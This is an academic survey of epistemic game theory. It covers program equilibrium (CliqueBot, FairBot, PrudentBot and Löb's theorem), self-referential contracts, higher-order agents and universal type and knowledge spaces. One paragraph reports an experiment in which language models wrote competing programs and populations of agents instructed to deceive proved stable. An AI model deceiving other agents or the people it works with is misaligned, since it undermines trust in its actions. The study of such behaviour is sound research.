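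An agent can also combine this kind of planning with learning. In one two-stage method, the agent first gathers observations that depend on both the world and Bob's actions. From these it draws a sample of plausible machines using Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each unknown part of a model given the current values of the others. It then uses the sampled machines to plan its own actions. The result is a set of weighted guesses about Bob's behaviour that need not include his preferences.

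An agent with a limited set of models can find that none of them fits the other agent's behaviour. A shallow reasoner facing a deeper one may notice that its predictions are wrong even if it cannot work out why. It can then switch to a policy that does not depend on its model of the other agent, or start exploring again. This keeps it from acting on a model it has reason to reject, but does not help it explain the other agent's behaviour.

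Finite-state models leave out beliefs about beliefs. Suppose two possible Bobs both use Grim, but one expects Ann to cooperate forever and the other expects her to defect next week. Their machines are identical, so Ann's prior over machines cannot distinguish them, even though she might want to reassure only the second. An analyst can restore the difference by making machines the states of nature in a type space. As with any strategies used this way, linking Bob's expectations to his moves then requires a separate assumption about his rationality.

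## Dispositions that depend on the other's disposition

Tit for Tat and Grim respond to what the other player has already done. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no past moves to respond to, but Ann might still be disposed to cooperate with people who would cooperate with her. Her choice then depends on Bob's disposition, and if Bob has the same kind of disposition, his choice depends on her disposition.

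### Why the definition is circular

A type that fixes only Ann's beliefs and payoffs does not capture this condition. Under the original payoffs, no belief about Bob makes cooperation a best reply. Under the modified payoffs used earlier, she wants to cooperate if Bob does, but she cares only about his action, so she would be just as willing to cooperate with a Bob who cooperates with everybody or does so by mistake. To describe the Ann we started with, the analyst has to make her payoffs depend on how Bob is disposed to treat someone like her.

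Type spaces avoid a similar circularity by introducing types as labels before assigning them beliefs (although the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox shows that circularity among beliefs is not always harmless). It seems we can do the same with dispositions, by labelling one R and then stipulating that people with R cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else.

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) uses a tax example to show what is wrong with this. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A reciprocal agreement is a law that exempts the residents of any state with a reciprocal agreement. If a model allows only this law and laws that set a fixed tax rate, two states can exempt each other in equilibrium, but only because the analyst has declared that they do. The model also leaves out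 laws that spell the condition out by exempting residents of any state that exempts residents of any state that exempts residents, and so on.

Conditions on the other side's action can cause a different problem, which is that they allow more than one outcome or none. Suppose two firms each promise to charge a high price if the other does, and to sell at cost otherwise. They keep their promises if both charge the high price, but also if both sell at cost. If each firm instead promises to charge strictly less than the other, they cannot both keep their promises.

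### Programs that compare their code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has players submit computer programs that can read each other and choose actions on the players' behalf. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

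Tennenholtz relies on a point that goes back to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, character for character, and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. If Ann and Bob both submit it, they cooperate and get 3 each. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Comparing two files does not require running either, so there is no regress.

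The same method works in any game with finitely many players and actions. Every player submits a program containing an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If all the programs match, they carry out the plan. If one player's program differs, the others hold her to her minimax value, the lowest payoff they can impose on a player who responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that players can reach by choosing actions independently, possibly at random, and that give each player at least her minimax value. In the prisoner's dilemma this value is 1, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, but so are mutual defection and many unequal outcomes.

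CliqueBot is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a change as trivial as an added comment makes two otherwise identical copies defect against each other. An exact match is far too narrow a definition of "those who would cooperate with me". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

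Ann's program could instead run Bob's to see what it does. If Bob's program also begins by running hers, neither ever finishes.

### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Barasz and colleagues have an agent prove something about the other program instead of running it. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so arithmetic can express statements about both. The formula $\Box\varphi$ means "there is a proof of $\varphi$". If the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program does too.

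The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their definitions. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. It states that if the axioms prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then they prove $\varphi$. The theorem is surprising because $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ appears to mean only that $\varphi$ is true if it is provable. The standard argument runs as follows.

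1. Use the numbering to construct a sentence $\psi$ that is provably equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$", or $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
2. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. Then $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ is provable. So is $\Box\psi$, because one can always prove that an existing proof exists. Together they give a proof of $\varphi$. The axioms are strong enough to carry out this reasoning themselves, so they prove $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
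3. By assumption they also prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. They therefore prove $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
4. This last formula is equivalent to $\psi$, so they prove $\psi$.
5. Since $\psi$ now has a proof, they prove $\Box\psi$, and step 3 gives $\varphi$.

Now let $A$ be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and $B$ the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. By the definition of FairBot, the axioms prove $\Box B \rightarrow A$ and $\Box A \rightarrow B$. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each, so they also prove

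$$\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B).$$

Löb's theorem then gives a proof of $A \wedge B$, so each search succeeds and both programs cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the last step, from proof to behaviour, assumes that the formal system is sound. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The argument uses only the condition under which each program cooperates, not the program's text. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do many pairs that search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues extend this to what they call modal agents, whose actions depend only on what they can prove about the other program's behaviour towards them and towards certain simpler programs. They prove that such an agent treats two programs alike whenever one can prove in arithmetic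 that the two behave alike. This answers the objection about added comments, which change a program's text but not its behaviour.

The outcome still depends on exactly what each program searches for. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a fixed length with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Given a large enough limit on proof length, two CupodBots defect against each other even though each cooperates by default, because Löb's theorem now supplies a proof of mutual defection. When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. The swap turns each program into the other and every proof into another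 proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot must be the one that defects, because no program can exploit it.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, and they answer readers who might think it a virtue with the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is a CooperateBot in a prisoner's dilemma with its host, and the host would cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends. Few people would feel obliged to do so, because the virus's behaviour does not depend on a prediction of what they will do.

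PrudentBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove two things:

- that the program cooperates with PrudentBot;
- that the program defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test. These are the payoffs to the program in each row, using Ann and Bob's original numbers:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
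| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists, which amounts to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs the second test in PA+1, which adds that consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

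PrudentBot's choice depends partly on what Bob would do in a game that he is not playing. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent needs some test of this kind to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Both provably cooperate with anything that provably cooperates with FairBot, so an agent whose choice depends only on how the other program acts toward it must cooperate with CooperateBot if it cooperates with FairBot.

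But no program does best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. For any two modal agents that ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues suspect that TrollBots would be rare in practice, but they leave open whether this can be stated formally.

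Programs that limit the length of the proofs they search for face another difficulty, because a proof that a search fails may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that defects if its opponent is CupodBot and otherwise cooperates. A person can see at once that it will cooperate with FairBot. But the program checks whether its opponent is CupodBot by searching for a proof, and whether FairBot can prove within the same limit that this search fails depends on an open problem about the length of consistency proofs. This is an example of the logical uncertainty described earlier.

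### Contracts that refer to one another

Peters and Szentes wanted contracts that could handle private information and more than one kind of cooperation. They require players to write their contracts in a fixed formal language that includes arithmetic, where every text has a number called its Gödel code. A contract takes the Gödel codes of the other players' contracts and specifies what its owner will do. It never refers to the others' eventual actions, so every combination of contracts has a definite outcome, and the ambiguity about the two firms' prices cannot arise.

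The remaining task is to write a contract that cooperates with copies of itself. It can't simply quote its own number, because inserting the number changes the text and therefore the number. Peters and Szentes instead start from a template with a blank, $x$:

$$c_x(n) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } n = [\langle x \rangle(x)], \\ D & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of the other player's contract, $\langle x \rangle$ is the text whose number is $x$, and square brackets give the number of a text. The template means "Cooperate if the other contract is the result of writing $x$ in the blank of text number $x$." The template itself has a number, $k$, and writing $k$ in its blank completes the contract. A player with the completed contract cooperates if the other contract is the result of writing $k$ in the blank of text number $k$. Text number $k$ is the template, so this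 result is the completed contract itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this contract behaves like CliqueBot and is equally fragile, since any change of wording changes the number. Its advantage is that the language does not need the added word "reciprocal". Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, describe the more usual way to avoid the regress, which is to restrict the contracts that players may write. With Peters and Szentes's method, the same language also contains contracts that refer to each other without being identical, as when one state fully exempts the other's residents in return for a partial exemption for its own.

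The published version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012) characterises every equilibrium outcome in which players do not randomise. If players have no private information, the result is a theorem like Tennenholtz's, but if they do, contracts generally achieve less than a central designer could. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* identifies another limitation in related models, where a player's commitment depends on exactly which commitments the others have made. This prevents circularity, but it also rules out cooperation with anyone who makes a different commitment that would lead to the same decisions.

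### Types that care about personality

FairBot and these contracts specify what Ann does but not what she wants. Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, start from her preferences. In their framework, a behavioural type describes a person's observable characteristics and her personality, which determines how her preferences depend on other people's types. The original Ann, who values Bob's payoff if he is the right sort of person, fits this framework.

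One can avoid defining "the right sort" in terms of itself by building up personalities in stages, each drawing finer distinctions than the last. In a simplified example, people are either generous or not towards each person they meet.

1. Separate those who are generous to everyone, those who are generous to no one, and those who are generous to some people only.
2. Divide the last group by how its members treat each of the three groups. Reciprocators, for instance, are generous to everyone except those who are generous to no one. Cautious people are generous only to those who are generous to everyone.
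3. Divide people again by how they treat reciprocators and cautious people, and continue in the same way.

Every step uses only distinctions from earlier steps, so the construction is not circular and needs no code. Reciprocators' generosity towards one another is part of their description, whereas FairBot's cooperation with its copy has to be proved.

Some types differ in ways that this step-by-step description never captures. Suppose that Reds are generous only to Reds and Blues only to Blues, and that the two groups have the same observable characteristics. Both are generous to some people in the combined group and not to others, so each step gives them the same description. The same is true of two CliqueBots with different comments. A program can tell them apart by comparing their texts, but not by their personalities. Gul and Pesendorfer construct a canonical space of behavioural types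 and give a condition that identifies which collections of types correspond to parts of it.

The framework also distinguishes true generosity from strategic generosity, which aims at some later benefit. The table for Tit for Tat cannot make this distinction because it leaves out Bob's reasons.

### Agents of successive orders

In an online post, *My take on higher-order game theory*, Nisan proposes to rank agents by how far ahead they think about each other. Agents of order 0 are simply actions. Writing $A_n$ for the set of agents of order $n$, an agent of the next order is a function

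$$a : \Delta(A_n) \to \Delta(A_n).$$

An agent of order $n+1$ takes a belief about which order-$n$ agent it faces, so no agent takes one of its own order as an input. It returns a probability distribution over order-$n$ agents, from which the game draws the agent that replaces it. For example, a first-order agent turns a belief about Bob's action into an action, and a second-order agent turns a belief about how Bob responds to beliefs into a way of responding to them.

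When two agents $a$ and $b$ of the same order meet, we look for distributions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $a(\beta) = \alpha$ and $b(\alpha) = \beta$, so that each agent's belief about the other's successor is correct. We then draw the successors from these distributions and repeat the process one order lower until only actions are left.

Higher-order agents can exploit lower-order ones. In Nisan's example, a third-order agent commits to cooperating with 0.51 times its opponent's probability of cooperating. With Ann and Bob's original payoffs, if Bob knows Ann has made this commitment, his best reply is to cooperate for certain. His expected payoff is then 1.53, more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection, while Ann's is 3.98.

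Two agents of the same order may have several pairs of consistent beliefs. If two first-order agents each cooperate with the probability they expect of the other, any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. Nisan values a match by its worst consistent outcome, which here is mutual defection. These agents resemble FairBots, but the construction has no counterpart to Löb's theorem to select cooperation.

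Nisan calls the proposal a work in progress. It isn't yet clear which mathematical spaces guarantee suitable fixed points. Higher-order agents would also have to calculate fixed points themselves, possibly with a device called a reflective oracle.

### What the players have to see

Comparing texts requires an exact copy of the other player's program but no understanding of it. Proof search also requires a copy, and the program must be simple enough to prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, doubt that a large neural network would be simple enough. Nisan's agents need accurate beliefs, which could come from reading code or from experience. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, Ann's attitude can depend on Bob's personality whether or not she can detect it. To choose an action, though, she would need probabilities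 for his possible personalities, which brings back a type space.

Cooper and colleagues study programs that only need to be able to run each other. The simplest, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019, avoids endless simulation by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. When two of them meet, some simulation eventually cooperates without running another, and every program above it in the chain copies this. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average. A program that always defects would then meet with cooperation one time in ten, for an expected payoff of 1.4, compared with 3 for cooperating.

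This program also treats opponents alike if they act alike, and it needs no proofs. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so for small ε the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. This recovers almost all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, and they prove that simulation-based programs cannot achieve all of them without shared randomness.

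Language models can read code without proving anything about it or running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Strategies that use randomness were harder to classify. Because the opponent never defects, the correct answer is the same for Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim, and the question does not test whether a model can predict a response to defection.

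Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play each other over ten stages. Each model could read its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage. Later programs were simpler and relied more on past moves, often as variants of Tit for Tat. When more successful kinds of agent became more common, populations of agents instructed to cooperate were stable, but so were populations of agents instructed to deceive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency as a limitation, since agents outside a laboratory may not see each other's code.

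Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If the distribution always puts probability 1 on the true program, the result is an ordinary program game. If the distribution never changes, players are in effect choosing actions in the original game.

Partial information may be no better than none. Suppose Bob can always switch to a program that makes a different move but that Ann's program cannot distinguish from the original, and Ann can do the same. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria without randomisation then have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing only some situations has this weakness, because Bob can behave differently in the others.

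A variant of FairBot has a level of caution, and cooperates if it assigns at least that much probability to opponents that would cooperate with it. With a caution level of 0.7, it cooperates when it believes there is a 3/4 chance that it faces a FairBot and a 1/4 chance that it faces a DefectBot. It can therefore cooperate with a defector, which the original FairBot never does.

In an experiment with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the signal reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, this equilibrium required removing only 14% of the uncertainty, while for programs that required certainty,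 it required full transparency.

The sharp threshold depends on the eight programs and on an assumption about the open problem of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold. There is also no proof that more transparency always helps, because a more informative signal changes every program's input and may change how the program acts.

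## Whether one space can contain every possible belief

In the table of Ann's and Bob's four types, every type is certain that Ann gives $c$ a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. Nothing about the game justifies this restriction. An analyst could add a type of Ann that gives $c$ probability 1/2, and a type of Bob that considers her possible, but everyone would then be certain that her probability is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Roy and Pacuit, in *Of what one cannot speak, must one pass over in silence?*, call such restrictions substantive assumptions, meaning non-trivial facts that are common knowledge in a model. Here they are common knowledge only because the model has no state where they fail. The usual remedy is to enlarge the model. But if every model leaves out some beliefs that a larger one includes, a conclusion drawn from any model might depend on what that model leaves out.

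Meier (2006) notes in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces* that players can explain each other's surprising moves only if the space contains the types the explanation requires. If the analyst leaves out every type of Bob with a reason to defect after a round of cooperation, Ann has to treat his defection as a mistake.

A universal space would remove the worry. It is a space into which every other space with the same states of nature has exactly one belief-preserving map. A map preserves beliefs if the image of each type $a_1$ gives every set the same probability that $a_1$ gives to the points that the map sends into that set.

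### Universality and completeness

Unlike universality, which compares a space with other spaces, completeness is a property of a single space. A type space is complete if every distribution over the states of nature and Bob's types is the belief of some type of Ann, and the same holds with Ann and Bob swapped. The four-type table is not complete, since no type of Ann gives $(c, b_1)$ probability 1/3. Adding finitely many types would not make it complete, because each type has only one belief and there are infinitely many distributions.

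A universal type space is always complete. Suppose that no type of Ann in it held a certain belief about Bob. We could add a type with that belief, and the enlarged space would have to map back into the universal one. Each original type would map to itself, because the universal space has only one belief-preserving map to itself. The new type would then have to map to an original type with the same belief, which contradicts the assumption. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) point to a general version of this fact, known as Lambek's lemma, in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*.

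The reverse is not true, because a complete space can contain two types with identical beliefs. A map could then send a type from another space with those beliefs to either of them, so the map would not be unique.

### Probability with and without topology

Mertens and Zamir's construction gives a universal space if the set of states of nature is compact and all the maps are continuous. Its types are all the coherent hierarchies. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, explain where the proof needs topology. A coherent hierarchy assigns a probability to every event that concerns finitely many levels of belief. These probabilities are finitely additive, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A type needs a countably additive distribution, for which this rule also holds for infinite sequences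 of non-overlapping events.

A hierarchy can be coherent at every level and still violate countable additivity. Suppose Ann gives probability at least 1/2 to each of a shrinking sequence of events about higher and higher levels, but no combination of a state of nature and a hierarchy for Bob belongs to all of them. Countable additivity would require those probabilities to fall to zero. Compactness rules out such a sequence because, roughly speaking, shrinking non-empty closed sets in a compact space always have a point in common.

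Later authors replaced compactness with other topological conditions, but the earlier claim that every coherent hierarchy comes from a type requires some such condition. Heifetz and Samet constructed a coherent hierarchy, over states of nature with no topology, that does not correspond to any type.

Heifetz and Samet nevertheless proved that a universal type space exists without topology. They collect hierarchies that already come from types, instead of building hierarchies first and then asking which of them are types. One version of their construction uses formulas like those of the threshold language:

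1. For every type in every type space, record which formulas about that player's beliefs are true. Each record is a type in the new space, and types with the same record count only once.
2. Give each record the beliefs of a type that produced it, after replacing the types in those beliefs with their own records. It doesn't matter which type one uses, because the record fixes the probability of every formula, and these in turn fix the whole distribution.
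3. Map each type in any other space to its record. No other map will do, because a belief-preserving map cannot change which formulas are true.

The distributions are countably additive because they come from type spaces whose distributions are countably additive. Each record is a subset of a fixed set of formulas, so there is a set of all records even though there is no set of all type spaces.

Bjorndahl and Halpern obtain a similar result starting from logic. They build a canonical model whose worlds are all the satisfiable descriptions in the threshold language. Each description therefore comes from an actual model, as Heifetz and Samet's records do. If the thresholds are dense, translating the canonical model into types yields the universal type space.

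### The sober and the drunk

In a knowledge space, each player has a partition of the states into cells and cannot tell the states in a cell apart. She knows an event if it contains every state in her current cell. A knowledge space is universal if every knowledge space has exactly one map into it that preserves the state of nature and what each player knows. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, prove that no universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two players and at least two states of nature. This is true even if the map need not be unique.

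Their proof assigns each space a rank, which measures how complicated the facts about knowledge in it can become. Level 0 separates the states only by their basic facts. Each later level also separates them by who knows which facts from earlier levels. The levels continue past the finite numbers to $\omega$, $\omega + 1$, and so on through the infinite ordinals. A space's rank is the first level after which no later level separates any more states. Every space has a rank, because the separating must end, at the latest, once every state is separated from every other.

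A map that preserves knowledge preserves every level, so it cannot go from a space to one of lower rank. If spaces of every rank exist, no space can be universal, because there is always one of higher rank that doesn't map into it.

Heifetz and Samet construct such spaces with a story about a tossed coin and two players who are addicted to alcohol. Each player has a record, which is a sequence of positions marked "sober" or "drunk". Players know their own records. What else Ann knows depends on hers:

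- if she is sober at position 0, she knows how the coin landed;
- if she is sober at position 1, she knows whether Bob was sober at position 0, and so whether he knows how the coin landed;
- if she is sober at position $n+1$, she knows whether Bob was sober at position $n$.

When she is drunk at a position, she lacks the corresponding knowledge. The same rules apply to Bob. With records of length 1, the coin has two possible results and each player has two possible records, which makes 8 states. Each further position multiplies this number by 4, because each player can be sober or drunk there.

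When the records are infinite, each player eventually gives in and is drunk at every finite position from some point on. The first of these positions is the player's surrender position. Suppose Ann is sober at positions 0 and 2 only, so her surrender position is 3. She knows how the coin landed and whether Bob was sober at position 1, but nothing about his positions 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on. He might have been sober for the last time at position 10 and surrendered at 11, or a position later in each case, so she cannot tell whether his surrender position is odd or even.

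Position $\omega$ comes after all the finite ones. If Ann is sober there, she knows whether Bob's surrender position is odd or even. Suppose two states differ only in whether she is sober or drunk at $\omega$. Any statement that uses "knows" only finitely many times, starting from facts about the coin, has the same truth value in both states, even though Ann knows whether Bob's position is odd or even in only one of them. Position $\omega + 1$ then determines whether she knows if Bob was sober at $\omega$. Each later ordinal that has no immediate predecessor brings a new surrender position and a new question about whether it is odd or even. Heifetz and Samet obtain a space of any rank by stopping the records at the right length.

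### Continuity

Knowledge differs from probability at $\omega$. Suppose Ann is sober there and knows that Bob's surrender position is even. She does not know that it is in any finite part of the list 0, 2, 4, ..., because she can never rule out that he surrendered later. She therefore knows the union of a growing sequence of events without knowing any event in the sequence.

Countably additive probabilities cannot jump in this way. If Ann is certain that the position is even, her probabilities for longer and longer finite lists of even numbers must approach 1. For example, she might give probability 1/2 to position 0, 1/4 to position 2, 1/8 to position 4 and so on. The first ten even numbers then have a total probability of 1023/1024. Her probabilities for finite lists determine her probability for the infinite one, so $\omega$ adds nothing new.

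Heifetz and Samet show that their positive result requires this continuity but not additivity. Their proof needs only that a larger event never has a lower degree of belief than a smaller one, and that degrees of belief are continuous along growing and shrinking sequences of events. It therefore also covers some measures of belief that are not probabilities. Someone who knows every event in a shrinking sequence knows that they are all true, so knowledge is continuous along shrinking sequences, but it is not continuous along growing ones.

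Meier considers beliefs that are only finitely additive. This is a natural case because Savage's axioms for rational choice, the best-known foundation for subjective probability, guarantee finite but not countable additivity. Meier adapts the sober-drunk example by having a drunk player give probability 1/2 to each of the two possibilities she would distinguish if sober. Ann is drunk at every finite position from her surrender onwards, so for each later position $n$ she gives probability 1/2 to Bob having been sober at $n$.

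If her beliefs were countably additive, the probability that Bob was sober at position $n$ would have to fall to zero as $n$ grows, because he is sober at only finitely many finite positions. If they are only finitely additive, that probability can stay at 1/2 for every $n$. Her probabilities for finite lists then no longer determine the probability that his surrender position is even, and position $\omega$ matters again.

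Whether a universal space exists depends on which sets of states count as events. Meier fixes an infinite size $\kappa$ and requires players to have beliefs about any combination of fewer than $\kappa$ events. These combinations are finite for the smallest $\kappa$ and at most countable for the next smallest. He proves that for each suitable $\kappa$ a universal space exists and consists of the descriptions in a language that allows conjunctions of fewer than $\kappa$ formulas.

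However large $\kappa$ is, some pair of states satisfies the same formulas in its language but different formulas in the language of a larger $\kappa$. If every set of states must count as an event, no single $\kappa$ is enough and there is no universal space. Roy and Pacuit remark that universal type spaces no longer exist when countable additivity is relaxed to finite additivity, but Meier's results show that this is too simple.

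### Universality relative to a language

Roy and Pacuit respond to the impossibility result for knowledge by weakening the requirement on maps into a universal space. The usual definition requires such a map to preserve what the players know about every set of states, however complicated. They require it to preserve only the truth of formulas in a chosen language. If the formulas are finite, the canonical model is then universal, and the map sends each state in any model to its description.

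This does not contradict Heifetz and Samet. When formulas contain only basic facts, "not", "and" and "knows", the two states that differ at position $\omega$ satisfy the same formulas, so the canonical model merges them. The model loses what Ann knows about Bob's surrender position because no finite formula in the language expresses it.

Roy and Pacuit also include an operator for common knowledge, but this part of their argument needs a correction. They use the standard canonical model, whose worlds are consistent sets of formulas. One such set contains "$c$ is not common knowledge" together with "everyone knows $c$", "everyone knows that everyone knows $c$" and so on. No finite proof refutes this set, but no state of any model satisfies it. Including it as a world can change which formulas are true at other worlds in the canonical model. Restricting the worlds to satisfiable sets, as Bjorndahl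 and Halpern do for probability, solves the problem.

Another approach is to limit which sets of states count as events. A model then has to specify what Ann knows only about events that can be defined by formulas up to a certain length. With this restriction, Heifetz and Samet's method of collecting records also works for knowledge. Each record contains either "Ann knows $\varphi$" or its negation, which settles whether she knows the event that $\varphi$ defines. If two formulas define the same event in the new space, they are true at the same states in every model, so she never knows one without the other. This gives a universal space for knowledge and other non-probabilistic beliefs, and with a suitable definition of coherence, the space contains exactly the coherent hierarchies.

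The results fit together as follows.

| Kind of belief | Sets of states about which players have beliefs | Is there a universal space? |
|---|---|---|
| Countably additive probability | Closed under countable combinations | Yes |
| Finitely additive probability | Closed under combinations of fewer than $\kappa$ events | Yes, for each suitable $\kappa$ |
| Finitely additive probability | All sets | No |
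| Knowledge | All sets | No |
| Knowledge | Sets that formulas of limited length define | Yes |

For knowledge, the analyst must set some limit on the language but can make it as generous as they like. If the language allows countable conjunctions, it can express that Bob's surrender position is even, which distinguishes the two states that differ at $\omega$. It still cannot express differences that first appear at some later position. How much this matters depends on the analyst's argument. Assumptions such as "Ann knows that Bob is rational" need only short formulas, and it is hard to think of an economic application that depends on what a player knows at position $\omega + \omega$.

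A language can also be too weak to show whether a space is universal. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (Lorini, 2019) starts from belief bases, which list the sentences each agent explicitly believes. A state consists of the basic facts and one list for each agent, and an agent considers a state possible if every sentence on her list is true in it. The universal model contains all states of this kind and doesn't have to be built level by level. An agent with maximum uncertainty has an empty list.

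Lorini proves that a language with only basic facts, "not", "and" and belief operators has the same valid formulas in the universal model as in the class of all models, including those that lack some belief hierarchies. The valid formulas differ once the language also has an operator for "only believing", meaning that the agent believes something and nothing beyond it. If Ann only believes $c$, for example, in the universal model she must consider it possible that Bob believes $c$ too, but a smaller model might lack the states where he does.

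### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Brandenburger and Keisler use a similar notion in a paradox that they published in 2006. They say that Bob assumes something if it is his strongest belief, so that everything else he believes about Ann follows from it. Their paradox arises from this sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a set of states. Write $P_A(x)$ for the set of Bob's states that Ann considers possible when she is in state $x$, and $P_B(y)$ for the set of Ann's states that Bob considers possible when he is in state $y$. Neither set is ever empty. Bob believes that Ann is in a set $E$ if $P_B(y)$ lies inside $E$, and he assumes it if $P_B(y)$ is exactly $E$. His assumption is wrong if Ann's actual state is not in $P_B(y)$. The states in which Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong therefore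 form the set

$$D = \{x : x \notin P_B(y) \text{ for every } y \in P_A(x)\}.$$

Suppose the sentence is true when Ann is in state $x_0$.

1. Every Bob in $P_A(x_0)$ assumes $D$. He considers possible all of the states in $D$ and no others.
2. Suppose $x_0$ is in $D$. By step 1, every Bob in $P_A(x_0)$ considers $x_0$ possible. But by the definition of $D$, none of them does. Since $P_A(x_0)$ contains at least one Bob, this is a contradiction, so $x_0$ is not in $D$.
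3. Since $x_0$ is not in $D$, some Bob in $P_A(x_0)$ considers $x_0$ possible. By step 1, he considers only states in $D$ possible, so $x_0$ is in $D$. This contradicts step 2.

So the sentence cannot be true in any state. Replacing "assumes" with "believes" removes the paradox. Bob would still consider only states in $D$ possible, but he might not consider all of them possible, so step 2 would fail.

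The paradox matters for completeness, which here means that for every non-empty set of Bob's states in some collection, Ann has a state in which she assumes that set, and the same holds with Ann and Bob swapped. If $D$ is in the collection, Bob has a state in which he assumes $D$. If the set of all such states is also in the collection, Ann has a state in which she assumes that Bob is in one of them. She then believes that Bob assumes $D$, which is impossible.

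This argument needs $D$ to be non-empty. Ann is open-minded if she considers every Bob possible. Suppose that at least one state of Ann is not open-minded. In a complete model, some Bobs are certain that Ann is open-minded, and another Bob considers every Ann possible. An Ann who assumes that Bob is one of those who are certain rules out the Bob who considers every Ann possible, so she is not open-minded. Every Bob she considers possible is therefore wrong about her, so she is in $D$.

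Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, states Brandenburger and Keisler's conclusion as the theorem that no model is complete for a language that can express $D$ and a few related formulas. So choosing a language, which was enough to produce a universal space for knowledge, does not guarantee a complete space in this sense.

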